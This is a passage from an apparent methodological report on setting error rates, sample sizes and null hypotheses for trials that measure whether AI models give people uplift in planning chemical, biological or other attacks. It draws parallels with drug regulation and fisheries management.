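Lakens and Caldwell call the difference between minimizing and balancing "rather trivial" in their equal-weights example, and find balancing easier to explain. The difference is larger when misses matter much more than false alarms. For the one-sided design above, balancing at k = 0.1 gives a false-positive rate of 28% and a false-negative rate of 2.8%, with an expected loss only 7% above the minimum. At k = 0.01, the rates are 53% and 0.5%, and the expected loss is slightly higher than with no study. Minimizing can never do worse than no study, because the cut-off can be set so that the developer always acts or never acts.

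The best α also depends on sample size. With equal weights and the same effect, Lakens finds that it is 13% with 50 people per group, 5.1% with 100 and 0.9% with 200. A large trial can use a strict α because it will still rarely miss an effect of that size. The weights also matter less in a large trial. The distributions of results with and without the effect barely overlap, so most results lead to the same conclusion however the team weighs the two errors.

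### Applications in ecology and drug approval

The case for calculating α separately for each study has received more attention in ecology and medicine than in AI. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) argues that using 5% in every study sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives without anyone having considered it. The paper reanalyses three data sets to show how much the choice of α matters.

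One study compared tadpole numbers in eight lakes that had never had fish with three lakes from which people had removed introduced trout three years earlier. The fishless lakes averaged about 30 tadpoles per ten metres of shore, and the lakes cleared of trout averaged about 10. The p-value was 14%, so the original author reported no significant difference. At an α of 5%, the study had a 49% chance of missing even a difference of 90% from the fishless average. Weighing the two errors equally, Mudge and colleagues calculate a best α of 19% and a β of 21%, which makes the difference significant. They say that so few lakes can't support a strong conclusion, but that a difference was better supported than no difference.

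Another example is a comparison of crop yields on three types of soil, which gave a p-value of 2.5%. The best α was 0.7% if a false alarm was four times as bad as a miss, 1.4% if the two were equally bad, and 2.8% if a false alarm was a quarter as bad. The result was therefore significant only with the third weighting. An uplift team has to fix k before it sees the data, because a developer that chose its weights afterwards could pick the ones that gave the result it wanted.

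Mudge and colleagues recommend treating the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to, and assuming equal priors when nobody has reliable information. In an uplift study, there is a strong reason not to treat the errors as equally serious. There may also be a reason to assume unequal priors, which could push k in the opposite direction.

Drug regulation is a closer parallel, because its errors can also kill people. In a drug trial, a false alarm means approving a useless drug with side effects, and a miss means rejecting a drug that works. The conventional one-sided α is 2.5%. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimated the harm from both errors using US data on the burden of disease. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best α was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the convention.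 For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is death, based on the deaths it causes, its prevalence and the years people live with disability because of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. They assumed each drug had an even chance of working. Their method chooses the sample size as well as α, since a longer trial exposes more participants to the drug if it is bad and delays everyone else's access if it is good.

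The simple cut-off formula nearly reproduces their results. For pancreatic cancer, k is 0.07 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.1, and δ is about 2.8 for their trial of 1,027 people per arm. The formula gives an α of 27.5%, compared with their 27.9%. For prostate cancer, k is 1.4 and δ is about 4.3, so the formula gives an α of 1.2%, the same as theirs.

They also ran the calculation backwards to find what kind of disease would justify regulators' conventional error rates. A trial with an α of 2.5% and 90% power would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affected about 17,500 people. A regulator that used this design for every drug would in effect treat every disease as if it were less than a third as bad as the side effects of treatment.

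The same formula would have to use much less reliable numbers in an uplift study. Researchers can count how many people die of pancreatic cancer each year, but nobody has comparable data on attacks carried out with the help of AI. Even for drugs, the answer depends on debatable choices, such as assigning every drug the same side-effect score.

### When the costs and the prior are guesses

Aisbett notes that few researchers choose α by minimizing expected costs, and suggests this is because the costs are hard to estimate and justify. In an uplift study, a plausible change in the inputs can move the best α and β from one extreme to the other. The table gives these values for the one-sided design above.

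| Prior probability of a doubling | Miss costs 3 times a false alarm | Miss costs 30 times | Miss costs 300 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% and 5% | 55% and 0.5% | 85% and 0.02% |
| 10% | 5% and 21% | 22% and 4% | 57% and 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.4% and 56% | 4% and 22% | 21% and 5% |

This range makes it hard to calculate a single correct α, but it doesn't show that a team is safer using the conventional 5% and 20%, since those rates amount to a guess that k is 2.7. A team that misjudges k by a factor of ten usually has about twice the minimum expected loss. The conventional rates lead to about four times the minimum if k is really 0.1, and about 24 times if it is 0.01, so a rough guess beats the convention when k is small. But if k is really 1 and the team guesses 0.1, its expected loss is 39 on the scale used earlier, compared with 25 under the convention. *The quest for an optimal alpha*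 (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) finds that an α of 5% is close to optimal in some realistic settings, so a low prior or a high cost of false alarms can justify it.

A team unsure of the costs can use the average of each cost, because the expected loss is linear in each one. Suppose it thinks a miss is equally likely to cost 3, 30 or 300 times as much as a false alarm. The average is 111, which makes the best α 74% at even prior odds. Using only the middle estimate of 30 would give 55%. The highest estimate affects the average most, so it deserves the most scrutiny.

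People can disagree about the prior even when they have the same evidence. Mayo and Morey, whom Aisbett cites, argue that estimating the share of hypotheses that are true requires picking one group of comparable cases, and that no unique group exists. For example, a team planning an uplift study might choose a low prior if it compares its trial with the 15-team exercise and the 30-expert trial, neither of which found significant uplift, but a high one if it compares its trial with the study of 57 novices, who were four times as accurate with AI.

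Lakens and Maier reply that a researcher who doesn't choose a prior is in effect assuming even odds. But *Justify Your Alpha*, the article their software accompanies, lists the difficulty of specifying priors and costs among the method's limitations. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on Bayesian trials (trials that combine a prior with new data) describes the prior, which critics often call a subjective belief, as pre-study information. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), by medical statisticians, defends that description and adds that conventional trials already use prior information, for example to set the sample size.

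For an uplift study, the prior could be based on the model's scores on written tests and the results of trials with earlier models. Using this information makes the prior easier to check but leaves room for judgment, which a developer could exploit. If a miss costs thirty times as much as a false alarm, lowering the stated prior from 10% to 1% raises the best β from 4% to 22%. The prior therefore needs the same protection as the costs. Someone who does not benefit from the release should set it, or at least review it, before the trial.

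A team can also set error rates without a prior. The economist Charles Manski judges decision rules by their maximum regret (*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, 2022). Regret is how much worse a rule does than the best choice someone could have made knowing the truth. In the two-possibility model, the expected regret is α × C_false alarm if the model is useless and β × C_miss if it is dangerous. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so minimizing maximum regret means balancing the errors by cost alone. If a miss costs thirty times as much as a false alarm, the resulting α is about 40% and β about 1.3%. This gives balancing a justification that Cohen's ratio did not provide. However, the rule gives a wildly improbable danger as much weight as a likely one, so a team that used it would waste any good evidence that its model is harmless.

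### Very small chances of very large harm

Expected loss has a further weakness when the worst outcomes are enormous. Suppose a team is 99% sure that a miss would be three times as bad as a false alarm, but sees a 1% chance that it would be 30,000 times as bad. In the invented example, a miss that bad corresponds to about 250,000 expected deaths. On average, a miss is then about 300 times as bad as a false alarm. With even odds, the best α is 85%, compared with 21% if the team leaves out the extreme case. The result depends almost entirely on the 1% chance, and nobody could say with confidence whether that chance should be 1% or 0.01%.

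A critic can reasonably object that this kind of calculation would justify safeguards on almost any model, whatever the trial found. One reply is that a harm shouldn't be ignored just because it is unlikely, as in Neyman's example of accident insurance, and that avoiding a 1% chance of a quarter of a million deaths justifies considerable inconvenience. Another is that the deaths in such an example are finite, and the team can use evidence to argue about the probability, such as how many people have attempted such attacks.

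The first reply works better for a 1% chance than for one in a billion. As the probability shrinks, the estimate depends less on evidence and more on what someone can imagine. People can imagine remote harms from a false positive too, since needless filters might, with some tiny probability, delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. A team that counts only the remote harms of a miss therefore biases the calculation.

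A team can handle this by calculating the best error rates with and without the extreme case. If both sets of rates lead to the same action on the trial's result, the disagreement does not matter. If the extreme case alone makes safeguards worthwhile whatever the result, the trial cannot settle the question. The developer then has to decide openly whether to act on that possibility, because building it into α would hide the decision in a statistical threshold.

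### Using more than one threshold

Even with the right weights, a yes-or-no test discards information that developers need to decide whether to add safeguards. In the design with 64 people per arm, a gap of 5 percentage points has a p-value of 27%, and a conventional report would call it "not significant". But if the team began with even odds, the probability of a doubling after that result is still about 18%. At that probability, a developer should add safeguards if a miss would be thirty times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two would be equally bad.

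*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that future studies concentrate on how uplift happens rather than on statistical significance. It reports a pilot with people who had never worked in a laboratory. The pilot was too small to produce significant results, but the researchers identified several points where controls might limit malicious use while still allowing beneficial use. Such findings can make safeguards more precise, so that a false alarm does less harm, but they do not establish whether a model needs safeguards.

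Aisbett proposes testing the same hypothesis at several α levels and attaching a different action to each. Her example is a trial, funded by a pet food company, of a weight-loss diet for dogs. If the result is significant at 5%, the researchers encourage local vets to recommend the diet. At 1%, the company also promotes it on its website, and at 0.1% it manufactures and markets a new product. Each successive action has worse consequences if the diet does not work, so each requires stronger evidence.

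An AI developer could do the same with safeguards. Suppose k is 0.1 for a light filter that rarely blocks legitimate work and 1 for a strict filter that often does. In the 64-per-arm design, the developer would turn on the light filter if the model arm did at least 2.6 points better, and the strict filter if the model arm did at least 10 points better. The developer has to work out k separately for each step, comparing the extra cost of the stricter filter with the extra harm it would avert.

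Aisbett shows that if the ratio between the costs of the two errors is the same at every level, the expected loss of such a scheme is a weighted average of the losses from the separate tests. Its expected loss can never be lower than that of the best single threshold, but it avoids the full loss from the worst one. She suggests that researchers who cannot estimate costs or priors might use several default levels, and finds that this may do less damage on average than an "optimal" α calculated from a wrong model.

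## Comparing proposed error rates and their cost in participants

Few teams calculate error rates from costs and priors, so most need a general rule. They can keep the conventional rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends keeping false alarms at 5% and cutting misses to 5% as well. Other options are to raise the false-alarm rate (α) to 10% or 20%, or to make the two rates equal. Teams can also give up formal testing and describe how the model helps people, as the researchers behind a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory advise.

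### What each rule costs

Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the model and that U\* is a doubling, to 20%. For a one-sided test, the normal approximation (which treats the gap between the arms as following a bell curve) gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. z_α is the number of standard errors from the centre of a bell curve to the point that leaves a share α beyond it, and z_β is the same for β. A rate of 20% corresponds to 0.84 standard errors, 5% to 1.64 and 1% to 2.33. For success rates of 10% and 20%, everything after the multiplication sign comes to 25. A study using the conventional rates therefore needs 25 × 2.49², or about 155 people per arm.

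The last two columns of the table show the expected loss from wrong decisions, excluding the cost of the trial. They use the earlier invented example, in which a false alarm costs $72 million and a miss costs thirty times as much.

| Rule | α | β | People per arm | Loss if a doubling is as likely as no uplift | Loss if a doubling has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 5% | 20% | 155 | $218 million | $8 million |
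| Convention with the rates swapped | 20% | 5% | 155 | $61 million | $15 million |
| Equal rates of 10% | 10% | 10% | 165 | $112 million | $9 million |
| Usual α, 95% power | 5% | 5% | 271 | $56 million | $5 million |
| Relaxed α, 99% power | 20% | 1% | 251 | $18 million | $14 million |
| Usual α, 99% power | 5% | 1% | 395 | $13 million | $4 million |
| Strict α, 80% power | 0.5% | 20% | 292 | $216 million | $5 million |
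| No trial (better of always or never adding safeguards) | – | – | 0 | $36 million | $22 million |

Swapping the conventional rates requires no extra participants because the formula adds the two distances, and their order makes no difference. With 155 people per arm, one standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the curves for a useless model and a dangerous one are 10 points apart. The conventional cut-off is a gap of 6.6 points. Moving it to 3.4 points swaps the two error rates without changing the trial. The formula treats the two curves as equally wide, which is not quite true, but a more careful version requires only slightly more people, 157 per arm for the conventional rates and 156 for the swapped ones.

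The swap reduces the expected loss whenever the weight ratio k is below 1. In the example, if a doubling has a 50% chance, k is about 0.03 and the swap reduces the expected loss from $218 million to $61 million. If a doubling has a 1% chance, k is 3.3 and the swap nearly doubles the expected loss.

At even odds, only the two rules in the table with a 1% miss rate do better than switching on the filters without a trial. Even 95% power is not enough, because a 5% miss rate still costs $54 million on average. But a trial with 155 people per arm would also do better than no trial if the team used the cut-off calculated for this example in the previous section (α of 55% and β of 0.5%), which lowers the loss to about $25 million. Improving the cut-off therefore saves more here than adding the 232 participants needed to reach 95% power.

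### The case for each rule

The best argument for keeping 5% and 20% is that if every developer uses the same rates, readers can compare results and no developer can loosen the standard for its own model. However, a shared α does little to make uplift studies comparable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* attributes the difficulty of comparing them to differences in who counts as a non-expert, which threats and baselines a study uses, how it scores plans and how it turns scores into a decision. A team can keep most of the convention's benefit by publishing its uplift estimate with a standard 95% interval, whatever rule it uses for its own decision.

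Raising power to 95% while leaving α at 5% reduces misses without adding false alarms, so people who disagree about how much worse one error is than the other can all accept it if someone pays for the participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* takes the 95% figure from Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. Many such journals already require 95% power. The paper also calls for equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore, before anyone treats a non-significant result as evidence of safety. In the example, 95% power with α at 5% requires 75% more participants than the convention. A two-sided test at the same rates would require more than twice as many as the convention, about 325 per arm.

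Relaxing α suits a team that cannot recruit more people, and it can also be the better choice for a team with a larger budget. A trial with a 20% false-positive rate and a 1% false-negative rate needs 20 fewer people per arm than one with both rates at 5%. It is also a fifth as likely to miss a real effect, and its expected loss is lower whenever k is below about 0.27.

Swapping the rates produces more false alarms. A developer that tested four harmless models a year would have a 59% chance of at least one false alarm at an α of 20%, compared with 19% at an α of 5%. Suppose that one model in ten gives a doubling and the rest give no uplift. With the swapped rates, about 65% of positive results would be false, compared with 36% under the convention, and staff might stop believing them. Negative results would be more trustworthy, because the chance that a model with a negative result gives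 a doubling would be 0.7% instead of 2.3%. A developer that wants to use a negative result as grounds for releasing a model without safeguards should care more about this improvement than about the extra false alarms.

Equal false-positive and false-negative rates are easy to explain, and with 155 people per arm, both would be about 10.7%. They favour neither side only if the two errors, weighted by their probabilities, do equal harm.

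*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people, recommends a stricter α instead. It recommends a p-value below 0.5% for new claims that AI caused an effect, and a sample size chosen with an α no higher than that. It gives this advice because early studies in a young field set precedents, so a false positive could mislead later work. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

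The guideline on sample size sets no target for power. A team that adopted the stricter α and kept 155 people per arm would miss a doubling 53% of the time. Keeping the miss rate at 20% would take 292 people per arm, and lowering it to 5% would take 446.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers every kind of trial, including tests of whether AI makes workers more productive. In a productivity trial, a false positive may lead a company to adopt a tool that doesn't work, and the paper names hasty deployment as one danger of overestimating AI. In a misuse trial, hasty deployment results from a false negative instead, so the case for a strict α is much weaker. The paper also recommends treating p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, so a p-value of 3% might count as "suggestive" rather than as a failure. It acknowledges that nobody has tested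 whether following the framework improves research.

### Describing uplift instead of testing for it

The Los Alamos pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten novices from the laboratory's staff. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Each worked alone over about three days to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more, and an expert helped people who got stuck.

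On the first attempt, one of the five people in the internet group and three of the five in the ChatGPT group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three and four. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group.

If the model made no difference, a trial with five people per arm would still show a first-attempt gap at least as large as this apparent threefold uplift about 26% of the time. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of at least four people between the arms. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a trial of this size would reach significance only about one time in seven.

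The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is too hard to measure, and studies will probably be too small to have much statistical power. They recommend recording what people do at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes. In an early version of their study, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment as a safeguard.

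However, differences between people are also a reason to randomise and to recruit larger groups, and a significance test allows for the chance variation they cause. Describing the results doesn't prevent statistical mistakes either, because a reader who sees three successes against one will draw some conclusion. A large trial can collect the same observations as a small one.

As a rule of thumb, the pilot paper suggests that the number of people in the group with the model should be about the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can observe a kind of success that happens about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would require 299 people. Observing a success also would not show that the model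 caused it, because someone in the internet group might have succeeded too.

The recommendation rests partly on the pilot paper's claim that uplift studies used for regulation or design are not currently "go/no-go" tests that need a single clear answer. That may be true of regulation, but some developers have tied decisions about their models to uplift results. Anthropic set thresholds of 2.8 and 5 for its 2025 trial. The score was below both, but it still led Anthropic to turn on stronger safeguards.

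Amazon's decisions followed its results more closely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes a test of an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. A measure of plan quality had to improve by at least 10% of its range, and the improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for testing many measures. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it.

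Only the radiological plans met the criterion. Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon trained it against the problems the tests had found, updated its content filters, and ran a second round of tests, in which the model fell below the thresholds. If the first round had missed the problem, Amazon might have released the model without those changes. The criterion fixed the false-alarm rate for each comparison but not the miss rate.

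### How much depends on the uplift to be detected

A team's choice of U\* and task can change the required number of participants more than its choice of error rates does. Every row below uses 5% for both error rates.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift ratio | Gap | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 points | 64 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 109 |
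| 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points | 271 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 389 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 596 |

The size of the gap in percentage points matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a fivefold uplift from 1% takes more participants than detecting a doubling from 20%. By comparison, cutting the false-negative rate from 20% to 5% raises the number of participants by 75% in every row.

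How demanding the recommendation for 95% power is depends on the size of the effect the trial is designed to detect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* pairs it with a fivefold uplift in its example, which takes 64 people per arm if 5% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. The same trial would have a 29% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%. A developer that would add safeguards if a model doubled the success rate could therefore report "95% power" and still have about a 70% chance of missing that increase.

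*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that very few people can complete without AI, because otherwise the model has little room to help. Studies using such tasks also need fewer participants to detect the same percentage-point increase in completion rate. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes 64 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes 130.

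These figures are unreliable when few people succeed. With 64 people per arm and a 5% baseline, about three people in the internet arm would succeed, and a bell curve describes such small counts poorly. A common correction raises the 64 to about 74 and the 155 in the earlier example to about 174. A team that expects few successes should simulate its trial many times before recruiting anyone, with the exact test it plans to use, and count how often it gets each error.

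Small counts also distort the uplift ratio. If nobody succeeds without the model but someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* interprets as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. Suppose the model is useless, the true success rate is 5% in both arms, and each arm has 20 people. A team that applied the flag to observed ratios would then raise a false alarm in 23% of trials, because nobody would succeed in the internet arm and at least one person would in the model arm.

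### Limits on the size of a study

Real studies are usually smaller than these calculations require. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, law, education and other fields. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A two-arm trial of that median size would have about a 44% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

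Amazon's paper lists earlier studies of weapons-related uplift, the largest of which had 153 participants in total. Amazon's own study was much larger, but had only 35 to 49 people per arm for each kind of weapon. None of these studies had 155 people per arm working on one kind of weapon. Many of them graded plans on a scale, which usually takes fewer participants than recording success or failure.

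The 2025 laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, a trial would cost $3.8 million with 155 people per arm, $6.7 million with 271 and $9.8 million with 395. These figures are rough because some costs do not grow with the number of participants. A larger trial can still pay for itself. In the invented example, going from error rates of 20% and 5% to 20% and 1% costs about $2.4 million more, which is worthwhile if the chance of a doubling is above about 3%.

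Planning studies need no laboratory, but they take a lot of staff time. Amazon invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Staff checked every registrant's eligibility by hand. Participants then worked in six-hour sessions, with one facilitator for every 5 to 15 people. They produced about 700 plans, and experts assessed each plan four to six times, for a total of at least 2,800 assessments. The paper describes this reliance on experts as a significant cost and suggests that AI systems could give preliminary scores for humans to check.

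Rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years, according to Paskov and colleagues, and the model can change in the meantime. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. If that happens partway through a trial, early and late participants are in effect using different models. This is more likely in a larger trial that takes longer to recruit, unless the developer provides a fixed version of the model.

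Larger planning studies also create an information hazard, the risk that spreading accurate information helps someone cause harm. Every added participant is another person who has spent hours working out an attack, half of them with a model that may have no safeguards. Going from 155 to 395 people per arm would add 480 such people. A harmless laboratory task largely avoids this problem, though it is weaker evidence of whether people could plan a real attack.

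A team can sometimes get more information from the same people. If a task has separate stages, participants can attempt every stage even if they fail an earlier one, as the Los Alamos researchers recommend. Amazon had some participants write a plan without the model on one day and revise it with the model on another, so each person served as their own comparison. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra four hours of work. A group that revised its plans using only the internet would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

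More participants cannot make up for a poor choice of task. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed mostly described difficulties with what a study measures and how far its results apply, not with statistical estimation. One pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others. Once a trial can detect U\* reliably on one route, a second trial on a different route may therefore prevent more misses than doubling the size of the first.

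A team that lacks the resources for a large enough trial should at least report what its trial could have detected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for this especially when limited resources led to a small sample. For example, a developer could write that its trial had a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25% but only a 29% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

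## Deciding who must prove what

Even a trial that could easily have missed a dangerous uplift ends in a decision about the model. Under the conventional null hypothesis, that the model gives no uplift, an inconclusive trial leads to the same action as a reassuring one. Researchers can instead assume that the model is dangerous until the data show otherwise.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The reversed null is the assumption that the model gives uplift of at least U\*. To test it, researchers calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the largest uplift compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. If the 95% upper bound is below U\*, they reject the reversed null at an α of 5% and clear the model. Otherwise, they keep treating the model as dangerous.

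As before, α is the chance of rejecting a true null, but it now limits misses, in which researchers wrongly clear a model. If the true uplift is exactly U\*, this will happen in 5% of trials, and less often if the uplift is larger. α no longer controls false alarms, in which researchers fail to clear a harmless model.

For a trial of fixed size, reversing the null has the same effect as moving the cut-off. In the earlier example with 155 people per arm, a test of the reversed null at 5% clears the model if the gap is below 3.4 percentage points, which is the same cut-off that swaps the conventional error rates. If the trial is made smaller, testing the conventional null keeps false alarms at 5% but increases misses, while testing the reversed null keeps misses at 5% but increases false alarms.

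Medical researchers use the same kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. In an uplift trial, internet search takes the place of the existing treatment and U\* is the margin.

An equivalence test checks whether an effect lies between a lower and an upper limit. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the assumption that the effect is at or above the upper limit, and the other tests the assumption that it is at or below the lower limit. Researchers conclude that the effect is small enough to ignore only if they reject both. With α at 5% for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

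Only the upper limit of an equivalence test, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends, matters for a decision about misuse, because a model that makes people worse at building weapons is not a danger. The result also doesn't have to be non-significant, since uplift can be statistically significant and still be below U\*.

### One result at three sizes

Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, so the observed uplift ratio is 1.5. To find the upper bound, researchers work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

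√(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)

where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two arms and n is the number of people per arm. They add 1.645 standard errors to the logarithm of the observed ratio and convert the result back to a ratio. With 80 people per arm, there are 8 and 12 successes, the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405 and the standard error is 0.428. The sum is 1.11, which converts to an upper bound of 3.0.

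| People per arm | Successes without and with the model | p-value, conventional null | 95% upper bound on U | p-value, reversed null with U\* = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 and 3 | 0.32 | 6.1 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 8 and 12 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 40 and 60 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 0.0006 |

A developer that looked only at statistical significance would release the model without safeguards after either of the smaller trials and add safeguards after the largest. Yet all three trials estimate the uplift at 1.5, and only the largest shows that it is below 2.8. The largest trial detects uplift but also shows that it is tolerable. The smallest can't rule out a sixfold uplift, though that bound is rough because the approximation works poorly with so few successes.

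With 160 people per arm, the same success rates give a p-value of 0.09 under the conventional null and an upper bound of 2.5, so the trial would not detect uplift but would still clear the model.

A strict α can also support caution if it is applied to the claim of safety. Under the 0.5% standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the largest trial here would not establish uplift. That trial would meet the same standard for the claim that uplift is below 2.8, with an upper bound of about 2.5.

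### What each rule encourages

Each rule limits one type of error to 5%. The next table shows how often each rule makes the other type, again with a 10% success rate in the internet arm and a U\* of 2.8.

| People per arm | Conventional null: chance that a model with 2.8-fold uplift passes | Reversed null: chance that a useless model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 67% | about 72% |
| 80 | about 14% | about 30% |
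| 400 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

A developer that wants to release its model benefits from a small trial under the conventional null, because a small trial is less likely to detect uplift. If the null is reversed, the developer needs a large trial with careful scoring, because anything that widens the confidence interval makes the null harder to reject. Amazon's criterion for material uplift relied on the conventional null, so with only 35 to 49 people per arm, even a large improvement could have failed to meet it.

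The reversed null would also change what developers publish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and four report that the result was not significant without giving the size of the effect. Nobody can calculate an upper bound on uplift from such reports, so under a reversed null the model would stay restricted.

Reversing the null does not protect against a biased trial. If people in the internet arm secretly use an AI model, the gap between the arms shrinks, and a large trial will clear a dangerous model with a reassuringly narrow interval. The reversed null also gives anyone who prefers restriction, such as a competitor or a cautious official, an incentive to keep a large trial from being funded, because without one a harmless model can stay restricted.

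The number of people a developer needs depends on how far the true uplift is below U\*. These figures assume a 10% success rate without the model and a 95% upper bound.

| True uplift | U\* | People per arm for an 80% chance of clearing the model | People per arm for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (useless) | 2.8 | 105 | 184 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 233 | 408 |
| 1 (useless) | 2 | 232 | 406 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,096 | 1,918 |

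The 2025 laboratory trial with novices cost $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with a 95% chance of clearing a model that gives no uplift against a U\* of 2.8 would cost about $4.6 million. A trial with an 80% chance of clearing a model with a true uplift of 1.5 against a U\* of 2 would cost about $27 million. Developers of models that help a little would often spend less by adding safeguards than by proving them unnecessary.

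### Power and precaution in environmental management

Environmental scientists had the same argument in the early 1990s about pollution and fishing. *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management* (Peterman, 1990) surveyed recent papers in fisheries and aquatic sciences that had failed to reject a null hypothesis. Of those papers, 98% did not report the false-negative rate or the power, and 52% drew conclusions as if the null were true. Peterman recommended putting the burden of proof on industry instead of on the agencies that manage fisheries.

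In a 1992 paper, Peterman and the legal scholar Michael M'Gonigle linked statistical power to the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a possible harm before science has proved the cause. With two colleagues, they then proposed a more detailed rule in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues, 1994). Regulators could require a company that wants to discharge a substance to test it under a wide range of conditions, find no harmful effect in any test, and show that every test had high power, for example 95%, to detect harm of a specified size. If power was lower, claims of harmlessness "should not be taken seriously". Whether to block the discharge would then depend on the relative costs of the two errors.

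Some scientists objected that the precautionary principle lacked statistical rigour because it meant presuming an effect without significant evidence. M'Gonigle and colleagues replied that these critics had overlooked false negatives, which statisticians can analyse as rigorously as false positives.

Their rule is close to a reversed null. If a one-sided test at 5% has 95% power to detect U\*, any non-significant result puts the 95% upper bound below U\* or very close to it. At 80% power, the upper bound can be well above U\* even when the result is non-significant. But the rule depends on the trial's design and ignores its data. Suppose that 8 of 80 people succeed in each arm. The upper bound is 2.2, which is below 2.8, but the result would not count under the rule because the trial had only about 86% power to detect a 2.8-fold uplift. The significant uplift in the 400-per-arm trial would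 also count against the model, although that trial rules out a 2.8-fold uplift.

Later statisticians criticized calculating power after a study is over. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) called its use in interpreting non-significant results "fundamentally flawed". Greenland (2012) noted that such calculations still appear in internal reports, especially for litigation, where they may support a claim that a study was adequate when it was too small to reach any conclusion. An upper confidence bound avoids the problem because it uses the result itself.

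Governments had meanwhile reversed the burden of proof in at least one field. In 1989, the Oslo Commission, which regulated dumping in the north-east Atlantic, decided to end the dumping of industrial waste in the North Sea that year and in its other waters by the end of 1995. It made an exception only for waste first shown to the Commission to have no practical alternative on land and to cause no harm at sea. The decision, as M'Gonigle and colleagues quote it, set no error rate, and they proposed the 95% power requirement themselves.

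### Reversed burdens in fisheries

Fisheries show why the starting assumption matters when data are noisy. Fish populations vary so much from year to year that clear evidence of overfishing may appear only after a collapse. According to Hilborn and Peterman's *The Development of Scientific Advice with Incomplete Information*, scientists studying several herring stocks in the North Atlantic and North Sea in the early 1970s did not recommend strong limits on fishing until they were convinced that fewer young fish were joining the stocks. By then, the spawning population had fallen drastically.

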